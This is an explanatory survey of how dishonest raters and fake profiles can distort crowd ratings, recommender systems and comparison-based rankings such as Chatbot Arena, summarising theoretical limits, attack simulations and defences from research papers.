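Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the honest minority can be when each reviewer gives only a few ratings but there are enormous numbers of reviewers. Every café is either good or bad, and each reviewer judges k of them, chosen at random. An honest reviewer gets each verdict wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The operator also knows the truth about a fixed number of random cafés. It can then work out nearly all the rest if

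α > 1/(2 − 2e)^k.

With k = 10 and no honest errors, the threshold is 1/1024, so more than 99.9 percent of reviewers can be dishonest. With e = 0.1, the threshold rises to about 1/357.

This follows from counting answer patterns. Reviewers who judged the same k cafés can answer in 2^k different ways, and an honest reviewer gets every café right with probability (1 − e)^k. So at least a share α(1 − e)^k of these reviewers give the true pattern, and above the threshold this share is more than 1/2^k. Since the shares of all patterns add up to 1, at least one other pattern must have a share below 1/2^k, and the operator can rule it out as the true one.

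For example, let k = 2 and α = 0.3, with no honest errors, and suppose cafés A and B are both good. The honest 30 percent report "both". The liars might bring "only A" and "only B" up to 30 percent each, but that leaves just 10 percent for "neither", which is too few for it to be the honest raters' report. The operator can't tell which of the other three patterns is true, but it has learned that at least one café is good.

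At the threshold, even this clue disappears. With α = 0.25, the honest reviewers give the true pattern a share of 25 percent, and the liars can divide themselves equally among the other three. All four patterns then have the same share, whatever the truth is. The same attack works for any k and e. Honest reviewers give the true pattern a share of exactly 1/2^k and every other pattern no more than that, so the liars can raise all the others to 1/2^k, and the data then contain no information about which pattern is true.

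### From clues to answers

For k = 2, Meister and Valiant turn the clues into answers as follows. If a clue rules out "neither" for A and B, and A is bad, B must be good. Any clue about A and another café likewise lets one of the two possible verdicts on A settle the verdict on the other café. So either "A is good" or "A is bad" must settle at least half of the other cafés. We'll call that the informative verdict on A.

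The operator guesses that every café has its uninformative verdict and compares the guess with a random sample of trusted answers. If they all match, the guess is right for nearly every café. If one doesn't match, the operator has found a café whose informative verdict is true, and that settles at least half of the others. The operator then repeats the process on the cafés that remain. After six rounds, fewer than 2 percent are left. For larger k, the method reduces clues about k cafés to clues about k − 1, and so on down to single cafés.

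A few mistakes are unavoidable. If we know only that at most one café is bad, finding the bad one, if there is one, could mean checking nearly all of them.

The number of trusted answers needed doesn't depend on the number of cafés, but it can still be large. To get 95 percent of verdicts right, the fast method needs about 320 when k = 2 and 21 million when k = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms. A slower method needs only about 700 when k = 10, but its running time grows at least as fast as n^k for n cafés.

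The number of reviewers is a bigger problem. The method needs several honest reviewers who have judged each exact group of k cafés, so n cafés require about n^k reviewers in total. For 1,000 cafés, that is a million when k = 2, a billion when k = 3 and 10³⁰ when k = 10. The 1/1024 threshold, which requires k = 10, is therefore impractical for any real site, and the realistic thresholds are 1/4 and perhaps 1/8.

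Meister and Valiant say that following longer chains of implications would cut the number of raters required for k = 2 to about n^(3/2), or roughly 32,000 for 1,000 cafés. They doubt that any efficient method can work with fewer than n^(k/2) raters. The 2016 algorithm needs far fewer raters, but methods that look for a few repeated patterns probably can't handle an honest share below about 1/k. A table with k ratings in each row can always be fitted exactly with k patterns, which are enough to represent about k groups of reviewers but not 2^k. It is not known whether one method could work with both few raters and few ratings from each.

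### Learning a rule from a mostly dishonest crowd

Sometimes the aim is to learn a rule that can judge new items, such as a spam filter trained on people's verdicts. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a share α of the labellers are always right and the others may answer in any way. The operator can also ask a trusted expert a few questions, called *golden queries*.

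Their method uses those queries on examples that divide the labellers. Suppose 40 of 100 labellers are honest. If at least 70 agree on an example, some of them must be honest, so their answer is right. If fewer than 70 agree, more than 30 people are on each side. The operator then asks the expert and drops the labellers who answered wrongly, who number more than 30 and are all dishonest. After this single golden query, the 40 honest labellers are a majority of the 69 or fewer remaining. For smaller α, the method needs at most 2/α golden queries and asks each labeller about 1/α questions.

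Dishonest labellers therefore have to either answer truthfully or reveal that they are lying. The operator can't ask every labeller about every example, so it estimates the split on each one from a random sample of labellers.

Even when most raters are honest, an operator who wants every label right by majority vote needs more votes per example as the training set grows. Awasthi and colleagues instead train a rough rule on a small, carefully labelled set and concentrate later votes on examples that the rule seems to get wrong. They train a second rule with extra weight on those mistakes and a third on the examples where the first two disagree, then combine the three by majority vote. If each rule is wrong on at most 10 percent of the kind of examples it was trained for, the combined rule is wrong on at most 2.8 percent. With this method, the number of votes per example doesn't grow with the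 size of the training set.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) allows honest labellers to make mistakes. Each golden query then removes some honest people too, so the method works only if it removes dishonest people at a faster rate. The proof requires honest labellers to be very accurate, with an error rate below α/16. It covers a crowd in which 80 percent are adversaries, but only if the honest 20 percent are wrong less than 1.25 percent of the time.

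Zeng and Shen also reduce the number of verdicts by asking people to compare items, which is often easier. Someone unsure whether either of two restaurants is good may still know which is better. Once comparisons have put 1,000 restaurants in order, the operator can find the line between good and bad with verdicts on about ten of them. Dishonest people can lie about comparisons too, so the expert has to check a few of those.

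### How trusted ratings can mislead

All these methods fail if the ring knows the trusted questions in advance. Suppose it learns which 250 cafés the manager will visit. Its members can rate those honestly, marking the 25 good ones, and give their other 75 marks to paying clients. Their rows then score as well as honest ones, even though three quarters of their choices are fake. The manager in the 2016 algorithm therefore rates cafés only after everyone else has finished, and a site that updates its list should visit new cafés each time. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that colluding crowd workers can often detect an employer's test questions because there are only so many of them.

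Honest raters can also make the same mistake. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60 percent of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. One golden query on that question would remove all of them from the crowd and keep any liar who answered correctly. Shared mistakes also harm Meister and Valiant's method. If all honest reviewers are wrong about the same 10 percent of cafés, then 65 percent of groups of ten include at least one of those cafés. In those groups no honest reviewer gives the true pattern, so the operator may rule it out.

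The trusted judges' ratings also determine whose opinions the method recovers. In the earlier example of honest diners split between quiet and lively restaurants, a manager who likes quiet ones will keep the rows of the diners who agree and discard the other camp's. Meister and Valiant see this as a use for the method. A company whose market survey didn't record which respondents were students could hire a few students to rate some of the products and then estimate what students think of nearly all of them. On a public rating site, though, readers would see the manager's taste presented as general opinion. If no large group of honest raters shares that taste, the guarantee no longer applies, and the rows that best fit the manager's ratings may belong to the ring.

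## How far can fake profiles distort personal recommendations?

Most of the methods so far give every reader the same scores. Film services and shops also predict what each customer will like, usually by *collaborative filtering*, which recommends things that people with similar ratings liked. In a *shilling attack*, someone adds fake user profiles to promote or demote items, for example by making an item look like the favourite of some group of customers. According to *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024), the motives include money, competition and influence over public opinion, though some attackers only want to make the system less useful. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) describes how manipulators got Amazon to recommend a sex manual for gay men to people looking at a Christian evangelist's spiritual guide.

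### Filling in a mostly empty table

A recommender's data form a table with a column for each user and a row for each item, and most of the cells are empty. *Matrix completion* fills in the empty cells by assuming that a few factors explain everyone's tastes. Suppose the only factor is how much action a film contains. If a user's score for a film, measured from the middle of the scale, is the film's action level times the user's liking for action, then one rating is enough to work out that liking and predict all the user's other scores. The number of factors is the table's *rank*, r. With 10,000 users, 10,000 films and r = 5, about 100,000 numbers determine all 100 million cells.

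The standard method picks the completed table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that agree with all the posted ratings. As in the method with trusted ratings, keeping this norm small favours tables with few separate patterns, or factors.

The method is fragile because it must match every posted rating. Suppose 100 honest users have given +1 to each of two films, and another user has given +1 to the first and not seen the second. The method predicts that this user would give the second film +1. If one fake user then posts +10 for the first film and −10 for the second, on a site that accepts any number, the prediction falls to 0. With +100 and −100, it falls to −0.82. Once the table contains such a strong pattern of opposite scores, extending it is the simplest way to fill the empty cell.

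If scores can't go beyond +1 and −1, it takes 100 fake users to bring this prediction to 0. But a fake user can still gain extra weight by rating everything on the site, when a typical honest user has rated only one item in twenty.

### Separating fake users from honest ones

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Matrix completion with column manipulation*, treat the table as the sum of two parts. One part, L, has low rank and holds the honest users' tastes. The other, C, is zero except in the fake users' columns, where it may contain anything. Their algorithm has three steps:

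1. Trim the fullest columns. If a user has rated more than a set fraction of the items, keep a random selection of that size and ignore the rest.
2. Find the L and C that add up to the remaining ratings and make the nuclear norm of L, plus λ times the total length of C's columns, as small as possible. (A column's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)
3. Label the users whose columns in C are not zero as manipulators, and use L to predict everyone else's missing ratings.

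λ sets the penalty for treating a user as a manipulator. Suppose k users post the same ratings, unrelated to anyone else's, and each of their columns has length ℓ. Putting the group in L adds a penalty of ℓ√k, because the program penalizes shared patterns less than distinct ones, while putting it in C adds λkℓ. The program therefore puts the group in L if k is above 1/λ². With λ = 0.1, it would accept such a group as a genuine taste if it had more than 100 members and reject a smaller one. The same threshold applies to honest users with an unusual taste, so a small group of them gets no useful predictions. Chen and colleagues mention such users, and point out that setting them aside at least keeps them from spoiling everyone else's predictions.

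Trimming prevents a ring from gaining influence by rating every item. The operator can't just delete the heaviest raters, because some honest people rate many items. An earlier version of the method had no trimming, and its proof allowed a share of fake users proportional to p², where p is the fraction of items that an honest user has rated. With trimming, the allowed share is proportional to p, so at p = 5 percent this change alone makes it 20 times larger.

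The proof allows fake users to rate any items in any way, but it assumes a lot about honest users. Their ratings must fit the r factors exactly. Each honest user must have rated each item with probability at least p, independently of everything else, including the fake ratings. Chen and colleagues suspect that the result would still hold if fake users chose their ratings based on which items honest users had rated, but they don't prove it. Real users also tend to watch films they expect to like, so the films they rate are far from a random selection.

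The last assumption is *incoherence*, which requires each factor to be spread over many users and many items. If only one honest user likes opera, nobody can tell that user's column from a fake one. The number μ measures how concentrated the factors are and equals 1 when they are spread as evenly as possible.

### The limit on exact recovery

Under these assumptions, and for a table with n users and n items, Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm almost always recovers every honest user's column exactly if p is at least of order r log² n/n and the ratio of fake to honest users is below about

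p/(r√r log³ n).

They also prove that if the ratio is above 2p/r, fake users can make any method fail with probability at least 1/16. (Both formulas take μ = 1, and the first leaves out a constant.) With p = 5 percent and r = 5, the second limit is 2 percent, so a ring far smaller than half the users can make any method fail with at least that probability.

To see where p/r comes from, suppose 10,000 honest users belong to five groups of 2,000, each with its own taste. Each film has about 500 honest ratings, about 100 from each group. A ring of 100 fake users could imitate one group on every film except one and lie about that one. The operator then sees two sets of about 100 people who seem to share the same taste but disagree about one film, and can't tell which set is real. The ring makes up only 1 percent of the site's users, which is p/r, but half of the people whose opinion matters for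 this prediction. The one-half barrier still applies, but to these roughly 200 raters instead of the whole site.

There is a wide gap between what Chen and colleagues prove possible and what they prove impossible. With 10,000 users, p = 5 percent and r = 5, the first formula allows less than a tenth of one fake user if the unknown constant is 1. With a million users and a million items, it allows one or two. The proof is therefore mainly useful for showing how the limit depends on p and r. If r stays fixed as the site grows, the proof matches the impossibility result up to logarithms. The gap is smaller for a completely filled table. *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* (2010) had already shown how to tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted users in that case, and Chen and colleagues' impossibility result implies that its guarantee of a ratio of order 1/r can't be improved by more than a constant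 factor.

The algorithm did much better in simulations than the proof promises. Chen and colleagues generated tables of 400 by 400 with rank 4 and hid 60 or 80 percent of the honest entries. The fake users worked together and resembled one honest user. Standard completion gave large errors, and so did a method designed for false entries scattered around the table, because a fake user's false entries all lie in one column. The new algorithm had lower errors throughout, and it withstood more fake users when more ratings were visible. (Methods for scattered errors suit hijacked accounts better. *RGNMR* (2025) finds that many of them need a lot of ratings or fail if the operator guesses the rank wrongly by one, and offers a method meant to avoid both problems.)

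When the fake users posted random numbers independently, the algorithm recovered the tastes of 200 honest users among 800 fake ones. Uncoordinated spam is easy to separate because it contains no shared pattern. But all these tables were synthetic and followed the low-rank assumption exactly.

### Learning from the user's own ratings

Yan and Van Roy study how much, on average, fake profiles change the predictions for one honest user as that user rates more products. They do not require exact recovery.

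Their result covers algorithms they call *linear*. A linear algorithm uses the stored profiles to assign a probability to every complete list of ratings a new user might have. The probabilities it learns from two sets of profiles together must equal the average of those it would learn from each set alone, weighted by the size of each set. When a share ε of the profiles is fake, the probabilities are therefore a mixture, with weight 1 − ε on those learned from the honest profiles and ε on those learned from the fake ones. The algorithm then updates these weights as the user rates things.

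For example, if ε = 0.1, the fake profiles start with odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that, for each of the user's first five ratings, they assigned the user's score half the probability that the honest profiles did. The odds halve five times, to 1 to 288, and the fake profiles have almost no influence left. If they instead predict the user's ratings as well as the honest profiles do, they keep their weight but do no harm on those products.

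The proof takes only a few lines. Whatever ratings a user gives, the mixture assigns them at least 1 − ε times the probability that the honest profiles alone would assign. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − ε)). For a whole sequence of ratings, that logarithm is the sum of the logarithms for the individual predictions, so the total can't exceed this amount however many products the user rates. Yan and Van Roy define distortion as the average of these logarithms, for a user whose tastes follow the honest profiles. After h products it is at most

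(1/h) ln(1/(1 − ε)).

A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the shift in predicted scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square shift is at most

√(ln(1/(1 − ε))/(2h)).

For thumbs-up-or-down predictions, the same number limits the average loss of accuracy. Suppose a system would predict 80 percent of ratings correctly without manipulation, but 10 percent of its data is fake. If it asks new users to rate 21 products before it recommends anything (h = 21), the limit is 0.05, so its accuracy stays at about 75 percent or higher. The table gives the largest possible loss, in percentage points, for other cases.

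| Dishonest share ε | 5 ratings | 21 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 48.0 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

The bound holds even when most profiles are fake, because the user's own ratings act as trusted ratings. It also holds if the ring knows the algorithm and every honest profile. However, the user must resemble the honest profiles. If nobody else shares the user's tastes, the fake profiles may fit just as well as the real ones.

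### Why nearest neighbours can fail

Many commercial systems have used *nearest-neighbour* methods, which find the stored profiles most similar to a user's and average their ratings. Yan and Van Roy show that the bound doesn't hold for these methods. In their example, half the profiles are fake, and honest users all agree but have each rated only some of the products. Every honest profile has a fake counterpart that is equally similar to the user, however long the user's history. On every second product, a third of the nearest neighbours are fakes with the wrong rating, so the method predicts 2/3 when it should predict 1. The root-mean-square shift therefore stays at 0.24 as the user's history grows. For a linear algorithm with half its data fake, the bound is below 0.24 after seven ratings and reaches 0.06 after a hundred.

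The difference arises because a linear algorithm takes weight away from profiles that predicted badly, whereas a nearest-neighbour method only counts similarities. An honest profile may also drop out of the neighbourhood because its owner hasn't rated the product. Using the median of the neighbours' ratings can help, as it did in the film experiment by Garcin and colleagues, but not if most of the neighbours are fake.

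Yan and Van Roy tested this on 5,000 Netflix users who had given 200,000 ratings to 500 films. They used the ratings of 4,000 users as honest data, kept the other 1,000 users for testing, and added enough fake profiles promoting half the films to make ε 10, 30 or 50 percent. They compared a ten-nearest-neighbour method with kernel density estimation and a naive Bayes algorithm. Kernel density estimation is a linear algorithm that treats each stored profile as a rough description of a possible user. The naive Bayes algorithm sorts users into types and, under certain conditions, behaves like a linear algorithm when it has enough data.

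The shifts for both of these stayed below the theoretical limit at every dishonest share, while those for the nearest-neighbour method went far above it. All three methods became less distorted as test users supplied more ratings. The two more robust methods were also more accurate for users with long histories, with naive Bayes making the smallest prediction errors and the nearest-neighbour method the largest. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system, though Yan and Van Roy hadn't tuned them for accuracy.

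With short histories, kernel density estimation was the most robust of the three because it treats a missing rating as if it could be any score. Suppose half the honest users give a film the top score of 1 and the rest don't rate it, and an equal number of fake users do the same with the bottom score of 0. For a new user, the nearest-neighbour prediction drops from 1 to 1/2, while the kernel prediction drops half as far, from about 3/4 to 1/2. The drawback, as with the regularised median, is that a film with few ratings always gets a prediction near the middle.

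### One percent or fifty percent

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues find that 1 or 2 percent fake users can defeat every method, but they count a method as failing if a single honest user's prediction for a single film is wrong. Yan and Van Roy average over all the films a user rates, and find that even 50 percent fake users need not do much harm.

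Both results apply to the ring of 100 that imitates one group and lies about one film. It prevents exact recovery, but for someone who has rated 100 films, a ring of that size can reduce a linear algorithm's accuracy by at most 0.7 points on average, because it lies about only one of those films.

The seller of that one film doesn't care about the average. If 10 percent of all profiles are fake and they match the honest ones on everything else, no amount of user history helps tell them apart. The fake profiles therefore keep their 10 percent weight and can shift the film's predicted rating by up to 0.4 stars. Yan and Van Roy state that they give no guarantee for any particular product. Exact recovery would protect every product, but nobody can guarantee it above roughly p/r.

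### Matrix factorisation under attack

Many recommenders use *matrix factorisation*, which fixes the rank r in advance and searches for r numbers per user and r per item whose products best fit the posted ratings. Wang and Xu (2012), in *Stability of Matrix Factorization for Collaborative Filtering*, analyse how stable the best fit is when some ratings are false. They assume the software finds that fit, but the search can get stuck at a worse one.

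Wang and Xu distinguish two attacks. In a *targeted attack*, fake users rate like honest ones except on a few items. Suppose 1,000 fake users join 10,000 honest users on a site with 10,000 items, each fake user lies about four items, and everyone rates 5 percent of the items. The bound on the root-mean-square error then has one part from the attack, which is at most 0.22 stars, and one part that exists even without an attack, which is 1.1 stars if its unknown constant is 1. Both parts shrink as the number of items grows, so Wang and Xu call factorisation robust to this attack.

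But the error is again an average over the whole table. If every honest user's prediction for one item were wrong by four stars, the mean squared error over 10,000 items would rise by only 16/10,000, or 0.0016. A targeted attack can therefore succeed completely while barely changing this error.

In a *mass attack*, fake users post ratings that don't fit the honest factors at all. Wang and Xu can then protect honest users only if there are fewer than about √n/(κ²r) fake ones, where κ is the strength of the strongest factor divided by that of the weakest. For 10,000 honest users and r = 5, that is 20 fake users if all the factors are equally strong and five if κ = 2. Because of the square root, the tolerable share of fake users falls as the site grows. Their proof also requires honest users to have rated more than a tenth of the items when there are 10,000.

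Wang and Xu's simulations, with 1,000 honest users and r = 10, are consistent with this. Errors stayed small under the targeted attack but rose sharply with the number of mass attackers. When there were few mass attackers, most of the error was in predictions for the attackers themselves, where accuracy doesn't matter. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that factorisation may have looked safe in experiments because the usual attacks were designed for nearest-neighbour methods.

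Klopp, Lounici and Tsybakov (2014), in *Robust Matrix Completion*, give a better guarantee for average error by penalising the two parts of the table as Chen and colleagues do, but allowing random error in the ratings. They don't require incoherence or uniformly random sampling, and the operator needs to know only the limits of the rating scale. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and measuring scores in units of half the scale, the average squared error is at most

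(r × the larger side of the table + number of fake ratings)/(number of honest ratings) + share of fake users.

They prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. If 10,000 users each rate 500 of 10,000 items, 100 of the users are fake, and r = 5, each of the three contributions is about 0.01. The total is then 0.03, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.35 stars. If the fake users rate all 10,000 items instead, the total rises to 0.22 and the typical error to 0.94 stars. So limiting how many ratings count from any one account helps, even with this method.

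### Guarantees for the recommended list

Users see a short list of recommendations but rarely the predicted scores behind it. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that guarantees part of this list will remain despite fake profiles. The system trains many recommenders, each on a small random sample of users, and shows each person the items that the most recommenders chose for them. If a site has 10,000 honest users and 20 fake ones, a random sample of 100 contains no fake users 82 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a sample of 500. Smaller samples are therefore safer, but recommenders trained on fewer people may predict tastes less accurately.

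The system uses the votes for each item to calculate how many of a user's top recommendations must stay on the list, no matter what ratings up to e fake users post. The calculation works with any underlying recommender. In tests on MovieLens, a standard research dataset of film ratings, the system's recommendations without an attack were about as good as those of a single recommender trained on all users.

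The guarantee covers attacks that aim to make recommendations worse in general. Even if eight of ten recommendations are certain to survive, a promoted film may take one of the other two places. Jia and colleagues also calculate the guarantee from a table without fake users, and an operator may not have such a table.

In *Adversarial Online Collaborative Filtering*, Pasteris, Vitale and colleagues (2023) study a system that learns as it recommends and never shows anyone the same item twice. They bound how many more unwanted recommendations it makes than a system that knew everyone's tastes. The bound allows for users and items that don't fit the assumed clusters, but each one can raise it, leaving out constants, by as many mistakes as there are users and items together. With 10,000 users and 10,000 items, that is 20,000 mistakes, or two per user. The theorem is about honest tastes that don't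 fit the clusters, not fake profiles as such.

Another approach is to train a recommender to withstand small changes in its internal numbers. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) proves that this reduces errors both with and without fake users, but the proof assumes a simplified model where tastes follow a bell curve.

### Recent attack studies

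Current studies use numbers of fake users close to the theoretical limit. The attack in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) added 60 fake users to a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 real ones, so ε was about 1 percent. The real users had rated an average of 166 of its 3,952 films, so p was about 4.2 percent. If five factors explained their tastes, p/r would correspond to about 50 fake users. All three defences that the study tried reduced the attack's effect when the fake users worked as a group. But the fake profiles were harder to find by looking for groups of similar profiles, because they were scattered among the real ones, while those of an older attack formed tight clusters.

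Such results may overstate the danger to a real site. *Spattack* (2025) points out that many published attacks assume access to all or much of the users' rating histories, which outsiders seldom have. Most proofs in this section assume attackers have that knowledge, so their guarantees don't depend on keeping the histories secret.

Some operators avoid the problem by not predicting users' preferences. *Solidago* (2022), the paper on Tournesol's scoring system, notes that collaborative filtering offers few security guarantees and leaves the design of a resilient version to future research. Contributors to Tournesol therefore affect only the scores of videos they have compared.

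## How many dishonest votes does it take to change a ranking built from comparisons?

Tournesol's contributors compare videos two at a time, and many other rankings use the same kind of data. Chess ratings come from games between two players. Visitors to Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote on which is better. The site ranks the models by these votes.

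### From votes to scores

The Elo system, developed for chess, and the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, both give every entry a score and predict each result from the gap between two scores. An entry with score x beats one with score y with probability

1/(1 + 10^((y − x)/400)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 100 points gives 64 percent and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent.

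Elo adjusts two scores after each result, by an amount proportional to how surprising the result was. Bradley–Terry is fitted to all the votes at once, using the scores that make them most probable. If there are only two entries and A wins 640 of 1,000 comparisons, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or about 100 points. With more entries, the best scores are those at which each entry's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Arena began with Elo and later switched to Bradley–Terry.

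One false vote changes a score very little. Suppose an entry has N votes, all against opponents of about its own strength whose scores stay fixed. One false win raises its win rate by 1/(2N). Near 50 percent, each percentage point of win rate adds about seven points to the score, so the false win adds about 347/N points, or 0.035 points when N is 10,000.

### Near-ties

A rank can change even when the scores hardly move. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), reported Arena's text ranking for early September 2026. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 points from 72,099 votes. By the formula above, about 157 false votes against the leader would close the gap. It would take about 415 votes for the runner-up, because the runner-up has more honest votes to outweigh. A false vote in a battle between the two moves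 both scores, so about 114 of those would be enough. (These figures ignore Arena's filters and the weights it gives to different battles.)

A two-point lead means the leader should win 50.3 percent of its battles against the runner-up, so a reader learns almost nothing about quality if the two swap places. Closing a 50-point lead would take about 3,900 false votes against the leader.

Some votes matter much more than others. A model that loses to an equally rated model gets half a win less than predicted, while one that loses to a model rated 400 points lower gets 0.91 wins less, so its score drops further. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough. In both of those votes, the second-placed model had lost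 to a model ranked below 40th.

| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues estimate each vote's influence, remove the most influential votes and refit the model to check that the order changes. The method can miss a smaller set that would also change the order, so its counts are upper limits on the number of votes that must be removed. The researchers suggest that MT-bench's ranking was harder to change because the benchmark used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. The removed votes need not be dishonest, and an attacker who can only add votes faces a somewhat different problem, but rankings are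 easiest to change when scores are close, whether votes are removed or added.

### Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

In January 2025, two teams estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank on Chatbot Arena. Both ran simulations on recorded votes and did not alter the real ranking.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. It treated 90 percent of the votes as history, added simulated false votes and recalculated the ranking. In an idealised test where the attacker knew which models were answering, 20,000 false votes raised the promoted model by about four places on average if the attacker voted falsely only in battles that included it. Voting strategically in every battle raised it by about ten. Even when the promoted model never appeared in a battle, it could gain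 five or six places, because Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together and a vote between two other models can lower a rival's score. Adding 100,000 honest votes from the remaining 10 percent reduced the gains by only about one place.

"Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging" reports that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. But several of its tests promoted a model that started in 92nd place, so they don't show that a few hundred votes would move a model to the top.

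*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that altering the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. Its simulated attacker correctly identified the model it was promoting 95 percent of the time and abstained when that model didn't seem to be present.

| Change in rank | False votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
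| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column matters when comparing the two studies because Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters, while the headline figure of a thousand counts only the votes cast. A particular model appears in only about 1–2% of battles, so casting a thousand useful votes can require entering tens of thousands of battles, which gives the site many more chances to detect the attacker.

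Both teams tested ways to detect false voters. One defence compares each voter's choices with those of ordinary users, but attackers who partly imitate ordinary users can often escape it. The site can make imitation harder by publishing slightly altered scores, because attackers who copy those scores are easier to detect. However, this gives honest readers a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes in which a strong favourite lost. Even when they discarded every vote against a model with more than a 70 percent chance of winning, the strategic attacks still raised the target model by six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes when a weaker model gives the better answer.

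The other recommended defences were logins, limits on how often each account can vote, and tests to block bots. They make an attack harder but not impossible. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and rate limits, and said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

### The leaderboard since then

Arena has since changed both its filters and its statistics. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it strengthened a filter that limits how many votes can come from any one frequently repeated prompt, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. It also strengthened a filter for conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and in January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently.

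Other changes affect how much each vote counts. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to battles between pairs of models that are rarely compared. This stops popular pairings from dominating the scores, but it probably also makes a false vote on a rare pairing more powerful. In May 2026, Arena increased the number of votes by also counting those from battles it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking.

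Arena has also added rankings that don't rely only on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as how often people download a model's files or ask it to try again. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a factuality ranking and an automated one, AutoEvals, both from July 2026. AutoEvals uses models trained on millions of past user preferences, so false votes could still influence it indirectly.

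The 2025 simulations predate nearly all of this, so their vote counts apply to an older, less protected leaderboard. Estimating how many false votes it would take to change the current ranking would require a new simulation with the current filters.

### When some comparisons are false

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) examine when it is possible to recover the true scores at all. They represent the data as a network in which a link joins two items if people have compared them and records the share of comparisons each item won. The attacker knows the true scores and can add, delete or alter links. To isolate the effect of lies, they assume in their main theorem that every honest link has so many votes that its win rate has no sampling error.

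The true scores can then be recovered if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, more than half of the links between the groups are honest. Suppose two cities have ten cafés each, and people have compared every pair of cafés within each city but only five pairs across the two. An attacker who falsifies three of those five links, out of 95 links in total, can raise the scores of all the cafés in one city by the same amount. All the comparisons within each city still fit the false scores perfectly, and so do most of the links between the cities.

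How many dishonest votes a ranking can tolerate therefore depends on which pairs people compare. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the pairs are chosen at random and there are enough of them, recovery is possible if less than a quarter of each item's links are false, and impossible in general above that. The threshold is a quarter rather than a half because an attacker can split the items into two equal groups. About half of each item's links then run between the groups, and the attacker only has to falsify half of those.

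The practical algorithm looks for contradictions. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C by 4 to 1. If A and C instead come out even, at least one of the three links must be false. The algorithm removes links until no serious contradictions remain. It is proved to work only when the share of false links is below a limit, which is less than a quarter and shrinks as the network gets sparser.

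These results fit an attacker who captures some pairings completely and leaves the others alone. They are of little use against an attacker who adds 5 percent false votes to every pairing, because every link is then slightly wrong and the theorem counts them all as false. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies dishonest voters instead of dishonest links. The honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model, while the dishonest ones know the true scores. The one-half barrier applies here too, because half the voters on every pair can vote as though the scores were reversed. Below that limit, the paper offers fast methods, but the number of votes they need on each pair grows with the logarithm of the number of items, whereas a fixed number per pair is enough when all voters are honest.

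Some systems choose the next pair to compare based on earlier answers, so a false answer can also affect which pairs they choose later. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) gives a method for this case that works even when the amount of false feedback is unknown.

### Breakdown points for rankings

Voters can also submit complete rankings, which can be combined into a *Kemeny median*, the ranking that disagrees with the voters' rankings on as few pairs as possible in total. A single breakdown point isn't very informative here because, as with star ratings, there is a limit to how far apart two rankings can be. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a *breakdown function*, which gives the smallest share of ballots an attacker must change to shift the result by at least a distance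 δ, measured as the share of pairs whose order differs.

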